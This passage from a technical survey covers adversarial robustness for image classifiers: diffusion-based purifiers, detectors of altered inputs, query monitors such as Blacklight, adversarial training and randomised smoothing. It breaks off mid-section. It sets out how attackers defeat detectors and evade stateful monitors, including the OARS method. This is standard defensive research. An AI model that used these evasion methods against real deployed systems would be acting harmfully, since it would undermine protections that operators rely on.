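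TARO, the 2026 purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, claims a much larger improvement. It adjusts the picture repeatedly, guided by the diffusion model's estimates at two noise levels. The high-noise estimate c contains the broad structure and little of the attack. The low-noise estimate f keeps more detail but also more of the attack. TARO moves the picture towards

c + γ · (f − c)

with γ usually set to 1.4. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.40 and 0.50, the target is 0.54, slightly beyond the more detailed estimate. With γ at 3, robust accuracy fell to 56%, so the setting matters a great deal.

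TARO's headline result is 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.41% clean accuracy. The attack used to measure robust accuracy took only 20 steps and used a single step to approximate the gradient through TARO's repeated adjustments. Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with EOT through the full process on 128 images, and TARO's robust accuracy was 71.09%. This may still be too high, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure in Lee and Kim's tests.

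A hybrid version did better in the full test, with 87.50%. It adds a second network trained on examples of perturbations, so it is less independent of particular attacks than other purifiers. Under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to zero, it kept 90.10%, only about 2.5 points below its clean accuracy, again on 64 images per trial. The hybrid may really resist this attack, or the attack may need to be adapted further to a purifier that works so differently.

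Wesego and Rooshenas show that such tests can greatly overstate robustness. CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts its input step by step, had a published robust accuracy of 91.1%. Each adjustment uses a gradient, so an attacker has to calculate how that gradient changes when the input changes. PyTorch leaves this calculation out unless the programmer requests it. With the calculation included, CLIPure's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

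TARO is fairly fast on small images. Five adjustments of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 1.38 seconds on an Nvidia A100, or about 11 milliseconds per image. But the robustness tests used 20 adjustments and averaged 20 draws per answer. If the time grows in proportion, each image would take nearly 0.9 seconds.

### Practising on a public purifier

Purifiers work best against attackers who have not prepared for them. Li and colleagues computed attacks on an undefended classifier of house-number photographs and found that DiffPure got 91.5% right, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.9%. Attackers who suspect that a purifier is in use can prepare without knowing which one it is. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations through one simple diffusion purifier and tried them on eight other defences, including DiffPure, JPEG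 compression and blurring. With a perturbation budget of just 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

The classifier behind the purifiers stayed the same throughout, so this attacker knew the model and had to guess only the defence. Many companies that build on open models face attackers who know the model in the same way. For these companies, the 87.5% from the shop pages applies to attackers who have not considered purifiers. Keeping the choice of purifier secret may add little protection against attackers who have considered them.

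## Detecting adversarial inputs and repeated probing

A detector only has to flag an altered input, not repair it as a purifier tries to do. The system can then refuse to answer, ask for a second form of identification or pass the input to a person. Some detectors inspect each input separately, and others check the sequence of queries for the near-duplicates that a black-box attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example.

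### Inspecting one input at a time

The most direct approach is to train a second neural network to tell adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. Statistical detectors instead measure how typical an input is, based on its pixels or the values it produces inside the model. Feature squeezing compares the model's outputs for a picture and a simplified copy, such as one with reduced bit depth, and flags the picture if they differ too much.

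Feature squeezing compares a model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. Suppose the model rates an ordinary photograph 90% cat and 10% dog, and the simplified copy 88% and 12%, so the differences add up to 4 points. It might rate an attacked photograph 15% cat and 85% dog, but 70% and 30% once simplification has removed part of the perturbation, a total difference of 110 points. An attacker who knows about the comparison looks for a perturbation that survives simplification, so that the model gives similar wrong answers for both versions. Warren He and colleagues broke feature squeezing in 2017, along with other combined defences.

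### Ten detectors, three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven early papers. Three used a second network, five used statistics, one blurred the image, and one randomly switched off parts of the model. Carlini and Wagner used the attack named after them, which is much stronger than FGSM, and measured the size of the changes in the ℓ2 norm.

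| What the attacker knew | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model but not the detector (grey-box) | Attack the model as if it had no detector | Six of the ten did much worse than claimed |
| The type of detector and how it was trained, but not its weights | Attack a substitute and transfer the result | 84% to 98% success against three detectors |
| Everything (white-box) | Attack the model and detector together | All ten failed: five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data |

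Attacks succeeded often even when the attacker did not know about the detectors. One detector, which read the model's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against stronger attacks, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another scored how typical an input's internal values were, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial example as more typical than the original 80% of the time. A third worked on handwritten digits only because the attacks slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original images.

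For the white-box attack on a second-network detector, Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and the classifier into one network. With ten ordinary classes, the merged network has an eleventh, "adversarial", with the score

(d + 1) × (highest ordinary score)

where d is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 5. If d is 0.4, the eleventh score is 7, and the merged network answers "adversarial". If the attacker brings d down to −0.2, the eleventh score falls to 4 and an ordinary class wins. A standard attack on the merged network, aimed at a wrong ordinary label, therefore fools the classifier and the detector at once. Against one detector this worked every time, and the average change to a digit grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

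The hardest detector to beat ran the model 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged the input if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it using a merged network, but this gave poor gradients and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Stopping there would have made the detector look like a fairly good defence. They then averaged over many random versions of the model, much as EOT does, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be five times as large, but they were still invisible.

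Their advice is still sound. They told designers to test against an attacker who knows how the detector works, to test on more than handwritten digits, and to report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. The noise-based detector in the 2020 retest failed against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### A hundred attacks in a million inputs

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a service that attackers rarely target. Suppose the service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks would flag 95 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alarms would be real, and a person who needs half a minute to check each alarm would take 84 hours to check them all.

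| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

Catching all 100 attacks would hardly help, since it would only raise the share in the first row to 1.0%. The detector that flagged 28% of ordinary pictures would raise about 3,500 false alarms for every real one. False alarms matter much less if the user only has to send another photograph than if the user's account is closed.

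### Detection with a certificate

Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that anyone with a robust detector and unlimited computing time could use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes half as large as those the detector handles. A detector that far outperforms the best robust classifiers would therefore also be a breakthrough in classification, so there is good reason to doubt claims of one.

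*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) derives a certified detector from certified robustness. The detector uses the margin, which is the gap between the model's two highest class scores. If L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input, then an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the margin by at most √2·L·ε. The attacker has to reduce the right label's margin to zero before creating one for a wrong label, so an adversarial example cannot have a margin above √2·L·ε. The detector rejects every input whose margin is below that threshold. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71, so the detector rejects an input with a margin of 0.4 and accepts one with a margin of 0.9.

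The detector is guaranteed to reject every input that lies within ε of a correctly classified original but gets a different label, whatever attack produced it. The guarantee doesn't limit how many clean inputs the detector rejects, and it holds in full only if the defender knows a valid bound on L. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this case on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have an L of at most 1.

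| ℓ2 budget | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

At 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the detector rejects 58.5% of ordinary images. A later passage in the paper gives 35–41%, but for versions without the full guarantee. The paper compares the 58.5% with 86% for a rule that rejects images whose certified radius, computed by SortNet, is below 0.5. According to the paper's formulas, the two rules are identical if they use the same L, so the improvement probably comes from how the radius is calculated.

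For ordinary networks, nobody has a useful bound on L, so two further versions of the detector estimate it for each input. On VGG16, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, both versions rejected every attack tested at 0.5, along with about 93% of clean images. The paper counts 79% to 83% of those attacks as certified, meaning the estimate of L was high enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the clean original, which defenders never see, so they can't tell which rejections the proof covers.

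When the attacker tried to maximise the margin, the certified share fell to between 24% and 31%, although the detectors still rejected every attack. A more cautious estimate of L raised the certified share to at least 99%, but also made the detectors reject about 98% of clean images.

The results on ImageNet look more practical. With a budget of 0.1 and a ViT-B/16 classifier, one version rejected every attack tested and only 3.6% of clean images. But that budget is tiny, enough to change about 650 of a picture's 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each. A 3.6% false alarm rate would also still reject 36,000 of every million clean images.

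### Watching for near-duplicates

A black-box attacker has to estimate the model's gradients, for example by submitting many slightly different copies of a picture and comparing the scores. One adversarial example usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, so a monitor has many chances to detect the attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed searching each account's query history for near-duplicates and banning accounts that submit them. Attackers can get round this by spreading their queries over many accounts.

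Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared queries across all accounts instead. Their monitor handles a CIFAR-10 picture as follows:

1. It rounds the colour values in steps of 50, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the picture and converts the contents of each window into a hash, a number from which nobody can recover the contents.
3. It keeps 50 of the 3,053 hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
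4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier one.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 windows, so near-duplicates have similar fingerprints. Blacklight also mixes a secret number into the hashes, so the attacker cannot predict which hashes it will keep. In tests on four datasets, it detected most attacks within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images were flagged. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes.

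### Learning from rejections

Every rejection gives the attacker information about the monitor. An attacker can submit pairs of similar pictures, making them less alike after a rejection and more alike after an acceptance, to find the smallest difference the monitor accepts. In the real attack, the attacker keeps queries at least that far apart and replaces any that the monitor still rejects.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues added this method, called OARS, to six existing attacks and tested them against four monitors. OARS raised Square Attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 93%, with an average of 218 queries per success. Another attack reached 99% with 1,540 queries. For every combination of monitor and dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would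 cost only $1 to $18 on commercial services.

A defender can catch more attack queries by treating less similar pictures as duplicates, but this also flags more harmless ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that show how it depends on the false-alarm rate.

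Newer monitors therefore use more than the similarity between two pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack's queries form a tree, with a cluster around one picture, then a step to a new picture and another cluster. Ordinary queries are mostly unconnected. OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time against this monitor, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The monitor needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, so it misses attacks that need very few, and Square Attack still succeeded 20% of the time on CIFAR-10. OARS was also built to get past a similarity threshold, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the monitor works against an attacker who tries to disguise the tree.

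In tests where attacks made up 1% of the traffic, the monitor flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. If 100 queries in a million were attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would lead it to flag about 400 harmless queries and 96 attacks.

Security cameras are a harder case because they send nearly identical pictures all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed camera stills with attacks and other images. On ImageNet, Blacklight had an average false positive rate of 42% with its default settings. The paper defines this rate in two ways, so the 42% may be the share of harmless queries flagged or the share of alarms that were false. Retuning cut the rate to zero, but Blacklight then caught only 54% of the attack queries.

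Their own monitor first collects similar queries, then checks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while scores for camera stills should vary at random. The monitor caught essentially all the attack queries, with a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. It also raised no false alarms on successive camera stills. A gradual change in a real scene, such as nightfall, might still make the scores drift and look like an attack.

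### Attacks that leave no trail

None of these monitors helps against an attack computed on another model. The attacker tries thousands of changes on their own computer and sends the service only the finished picture, so the query history contains no near-duplicates. Some attackers query the service to train a substitute model, but they can use varied, ordinary pictures.

Li and colleagues excluded attacks that use substitute models from Blacklight's scope, arguing that they succeed less often and that adversarial training can stop them. Lee and colleagues add that a good substitute needs similar training data and a lot of computation. But when a company has fine-tuned a public model, attackers can use the original as the substitute, which largely removes these obstacles. Because monitoring misses transfer attacks, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposed it only in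 combination with a defence against them.

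## Adversarial training

Blacklight leaves transfer attacks to adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures and teach the network to label the attacked versions correctly. This adds nothing in front of the model. In the 2018 retest of nine defences, only claims for versions of this method held up, and the leading models on RobustBench still rely on it.

### Training against the worst case

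Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ; θ) is the network's output for the altered picture, and E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker chooses the change δ to raise the loss, and the developer chooses the weights to lower it.

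For the linear "cat or dog" model, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attacker can shift the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, a shift of 1.93 in that example. A cat picture with a total of +1 has an ordinary loss of 0.31, but adversarial training uses the loss at −0.93, which is 1.26. A large weight now helps the attacker as well as the classifier, so training keeps it only if the input it multiplies is informative enough.

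Deep networks have no such formula, so developers estimate the maximum with PGD. For each batch of pictures, the training program does the following:

1. It attacks each picture with PGD, typically in ten steps of size 2/255, while the weights stay fixed.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked pictures, using their true labels.
3. It updates the weights once to lower that loss, then discards the attacked pictures and starts on the next batch.

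Adversarial training has to attack each image again every time it is used, because the weights have changed since the last attack. Each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards, as the weight update does, so ten steps make an update take about 11 times as much computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations more carefully and got nine times. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes in ordinary training, but only one in an attack, which doesn't need gradients for the weights. An ordinary update therefore takes as much computation as three forward passes. The ten attack steps take as much as 20 and the rest of their procedure as much as seven, for a total of 27.

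Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a proof would need an upper bound on the inner maximum and PGD gives only a lower bound. Suppose the worst change within the budget would raise the loss on an image to 3.0, but PGD finds one that raises it to 1.2. Training can then reduce the 1.2 either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for PGD to find, and the training loss does not show which has happened. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts suggest that PGD usually gets close to the maximum, but they tried this on only a few images.

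### TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked pictures, which tends to reduce accuracy on clean ones. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and others proposed TRADES, a loss that lets the developer set the balance:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

L is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the attacker alters the picture, and is zero if they don't change. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the predictions stable. Bartoldson's group set β to 5.

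Suppose two networks give these probabilities for the correct label, with only one other label to choose from:

| | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Ordinary loss | KL | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 60% | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 80% | 75% | 0.223 | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The more confident network has a slightly lower loss at β = 0.5, but the steadier one has a much lower loss at β = 5. The KL term does not depend on the true label, so a network that is wrong about a picture can lower this term by being wrong consistently.

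TRADES sometimes produces networks that are much less robust than they appear. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports runs whose accuracy under PGD was far higher than under AutoAttack. Talluri attributes this to gradient masking triggered by certain training settings. The problem affects only some runs, so a developer can't assume that a recipe is safe because it worked last time. PGD is also a poor final test here because the network was trained against it.

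### One attack step and catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single FGSM step reduces computation. By the count above, each update takes as much compute as five forward passes, compared with 23 for plain ten-step training. But it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses partway through training while accuracy on clean images and under FGSM stays high.

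*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 using a large network, WideResNet-28-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Plain FGSM | Random start | Stronger noise | Adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% / 74.72% | 90.64% / 71.47% | 89.27% / 73.14% | 89.02% / 76.14% |
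| 4/255 | 87.86% / 61.58% | 86.58% / 54.85% | 86.34% / 59.81% | 85.71% / 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% / 0.00% | 80.14% / 35.77% | 74.73% / 41.65% | 79.81% / 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% / 0.00% | 61.65% / 0.00% | 62.56% / 30.17% | 71.12% / 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% / 0.00% | 69.20% / 0.00% | 52.89% / 22.50% | 58.43% / 25.89% |

At 8/255, plain FGSM training gave the highest clean accuracy of the four and no robustness. A developer who tested only on clean images and FGSM attacks would probably have chosen it. The same failure occurred on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD fell from 25.86% at a budget of 4/255 to 0.08% at 6/255.

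FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget, so training on its examples only requires the network to have low loss there. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the loss on an image is 0.2 unchanged, 2.0 after a change of 4/255 and 0.1 after a change of 8/255. FGSM finds only the loss of 0.1, so training does little to reduce the high loss at 4/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches that point on its second step.

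Mehouachi and Jabari think the collapse comes from slopes concentrated in a few inputs. FGSM moves every input by the full budget, however small its slope. If four inputs all have a slope of 1, the FGSM step points exactly along the gradient, but if the slopes are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the step is about 50 degrees off because three of the four inputs move the full distance for little benefit. In their experiments, the slopes became sharply more concentrated just as the collapse began. This is suggestive, but the concentration could equally be a result of the collapse.

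The proposed remedy, the adaptive norm in the table, moves inputs with small slopes less when the slopes are concentrated. Training with it takes only 2% longer than plain FGSM training. With one setting, training still collapsed at a late stage on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of pictures with 100 classes.

The older remedies add random noise before the step. How well this random start works at 8/255 seems to depend on training details. It kept 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack in the table above, but another table in the same paper gives 0.00% under PGD with restarts for the same kind of network at the same budget. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so these were presumably different training runs.

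Developers can also detect the collapse by running PGD on some held-out images during training and keeping the version of the network that performs best. Pan and Yao (2026) did this with a smaller network in *FastAT Benchmark*, and plain FGSM training then retained 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The standard measure of progress is accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04%. By 2023 Zekai Wang and others had reached 70.69% using millions of synthetic training images from a diffusion model, and ShengYun Peng and others raised this to 71.07% by changing the network's design.

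CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures of its own. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more pictures and larger networks could take the method, so they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

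loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The group also fitted a straight line that converts this loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. Putting numbers into both formulas gives:

| Parameters | Training pictures | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
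| 316 million | 500 million | 0.64 | 78% |
| 3.16 billion | 5 billion | 0.57 | 83% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

Going from the top row to the middle one takes 100 times as much computation and gains five points.

The formula also indicated that the 2023 record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more pictures and reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The smaller network also takes less computation to run. With more training computation, they then reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. This run used 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic pictures, with one real picture mixed in for every seven synthetic ones.

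MeanSparse, by Sajjad Amini and others, holds the top score of 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. It modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing internal values that are close to their average with the average itself, so that small changes to those values have no further effect. This resembles the rounding that masked gradients in earlier defences, so its 1.5-point gain under a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence of progress than the earlier 30-point gain.

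No newer method has replaced adversarial training on the RobustBench leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison made in July 2026, found that the leaderboard's most recent model dated from 2024.

Pan and Yao question the scores from 2023 onwards. They cite a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which suggests that very large synthetic datasets can contain pictures so similar to those in the test set that they inflate the scores. If so, part of the improvement would not carry over to new photographs.

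### The ceiling and human performance

The 90% limit is less certain than the formula makes it look. Bartoldson's group also fitted a more complicated formula with a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a limit of about 87% by the same conversion. The simpler formula levels off at about 84% with pictures from one of the best generators they used. The group estimates that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

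To find out why the limit was below 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model had got wrong. They got about 64% right, 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions. If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the simpler formula.

The group classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the raters and GPT-4, which both labelled them, were so often wrong about them. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In others, the attack had drawn a plausible object of the wrong class, so that a picture officially labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

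The comparison favours people in one respect, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. It also relies on three raters who knew the project. Still, the invalid pictures make up 7% of the test set, so the usual budget of 8/255 does not always preserve a picture's true label, although its designers intended it to. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would have to give some answers that people would consider wrong.

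### What it costs on ordinary pictures

Papers on adversarial training usually report how accurate the robust model is on clean pictures, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel filled this gap for all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed in its four main categories. The table gives average accuracies, and the average clean cost against three kinds of ordinary model. (Some of the paper's figure captions give different numbers, which its own tables contradict.)

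| Data and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Cost: similar network | Cost: identical network only | Cost: best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

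Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the networks. For 94 models, no figure had been published for the same design, so Bunzel used the figure for a related network. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where only ten of the 38 models have an exact match.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points also seems to contain an error. The best CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which the paper lists as 20.21 points below its matched ordinary network. That network would therefore score 95.34%, exactly the accuracy the paper reports for the stand-in network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. At least one CIFAR-100 model has apparently been compared with a CIFAR-10 score, so the 14-point gap from exact matches is a better estimate.

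About a quarter of the robust models in the two ℓ∞ CIFAR categories had extra training data, while most of the ordinary networks they were matched with did not. An ordinary network with the same extra data would probably have been more accurate, so making those models robust may have reduced their accuracy by more than the measured difference.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, although the best ordinary model had reached 91.0% by then. Two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their matched ordinary networks, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The most robust ImageNet model, a version of MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under attack.

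Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how common and how damaging attacks are. If every attack on an ordinary network succeeds, the average robust CIFAR-10 model in the first row makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 12% of inputs are attacks. Few services are attacked that often. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model reduces total damage once attacks exceed 0.14% of inputs, or about one in 700.

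### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and others argued that no training method can entirely avoid this loss of accuracy. In a simplified version of their argument, one bold feature of a picture points to the right class 90% of the time, and hundreds of faint details together point to it 99% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way relies on the faint details. An attacker can reverse all of them within the perturbation budget, but cannot alter the bold feature. A robust network therefore has to ignore the details, which limits its accuracy to 90% however good the training is.

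Tianyu Pang and others argued in 2022 that the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a network to give the same label to every input within the perturbation budget, even where the change has made another label correct. Pang's group instead compared the network's output at each point with the true class probabilities there. A network that matched those probabilities exactly would have the best possible clean accuracy and no robust error.

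Both arguments are mathematically sound, so the disagreement is about which one describes real pictures. The 727 invalid pictures support Pang's group, because the usual test counts the wrong label as correct for them. They are too few to account for a 14-point loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, though nobody has counted the invalid pictures in that dataset. The faint details in Tsipras's argument may well exist in photographs, but people recognise clean and attacked pictures very well without relying on such fragile details. The shrinking gap suggests to me that much of today's loss comes from training methods and too little data, though some of it may always remain.

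Claims to have abolished the trade-off need careful testing. In 2024 Yanyun Wang and others said they had broken it with dummy classes, extra labels to which attacked pictures can be assigned harmlessly. A standard attack is designed only to push a picture out of its true class, so it can stop in a dummy class and achieve nothing. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls these classes a "safe sink" and introduced an attack designed specifically for such defences.

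### Attacks the training did not include

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kinds of changes it was trained on, but this resistance transfers poorly to other changes. In Talluri's own tests, for example, accuracy fell by an average of 23.5 points under each model's worst norm. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, a broader test in which Sihui Dai and others ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average over all the attacks had improved. The worst case is a harsh standard because it includes the strongest settings, but a real attacker can choose the attack that works best.

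Developers can train for a larger budget, but this lowers clean accuracy. In Mehouachi and Jabari's table, the adaptive-norm network trained for 8/255 classified 79.81% of clean pictures correctly, and the one trained for 16/255 classified 58.43% correctly.

Adversarial patches, such as printed stickers, differ even more from the perturbations used in training. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change each value there by up to 255 brightness steps, about 32 times the usual limit. Training at 8/255 includes no changes this large, so the network's AutoAttack score doesn't measure its robustness to patches.

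Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested visible changes to pictures, including coloured geometric masks, shifted colours and artistic renderings. They also trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on masked pictures. The network learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours.

They mainly asked whether ordinary training on more data makes a network robust without adversarial training. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. However, larger models usually get more data, and when they fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points and the effect of size only to 12.5.

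The choice of pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected pictures, and the attacks succeeded against it 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures came close but did no better. These results don't conflict with the scaling law for CIFAR-10, where the extra pictures went into adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues used no attacks that follow gradients, so a low success rate in their tests doesn't show that a model resists PGD.

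### What a small team can obtain

A team with one graphics processor can match the robustness of Mądry's model in an afternoon, and usually beat it. Pan and Yao trained more than 20 methods on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, using ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and no extra data. These are five of the results at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
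| Multi-step PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 1 h 56 min |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 1 h 57 min |
| LIET (one step) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| GAT (one step) | 85.10% | 49.15% | 48 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS (one step) | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 min |

Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, added six points of robustness and took about a minute longer. The best one-step methods came within a point or two of it in less than half the time. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, but they published the code, and Mehouachi and Jabari used it to get a similar result, 49.62%, with an extended version of their own method.

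Some of the fast methods are unreliable. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.64% for LIET. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% over three CIFAR-10 runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two runs reaching about 47% and the third collapsing. The same three runs had much closer scores under ten-step PGD. A team that uses one-step training should therefore train more than once and test every finished network with AutoAttack.

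Adversarial training is harder on full-size photographs. Mehouachi and Jabari took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and gave it 15 more passes of one-step adversarial training at 4/255. It reached 48.42% clean accuracy and 28.35% under PGD. Logan Engstrom's published ResNet-50 has 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD. A team that needs an ImageNet classifier would therefore do better to download a robust model than to train one with a short one-step run. Attackers can download the model too, but the 27.6% was already measured against an attack with access to the weights.

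A team with its own image categories can start from such a model and continue adversarial training on its own data. It should also train an ordinary network on the same data to measure how much accuracy it gave up for robustness.

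## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides the certificate that adversarial training lacks. The system classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common label, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a certified radius within which no perturbation changes that label. The radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm. The method works with any classifier, however large, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the model and the procedure. The guarantee has a small probability of error, which the operator chooses.

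### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value gets its own random change from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each picture, their program did the following:

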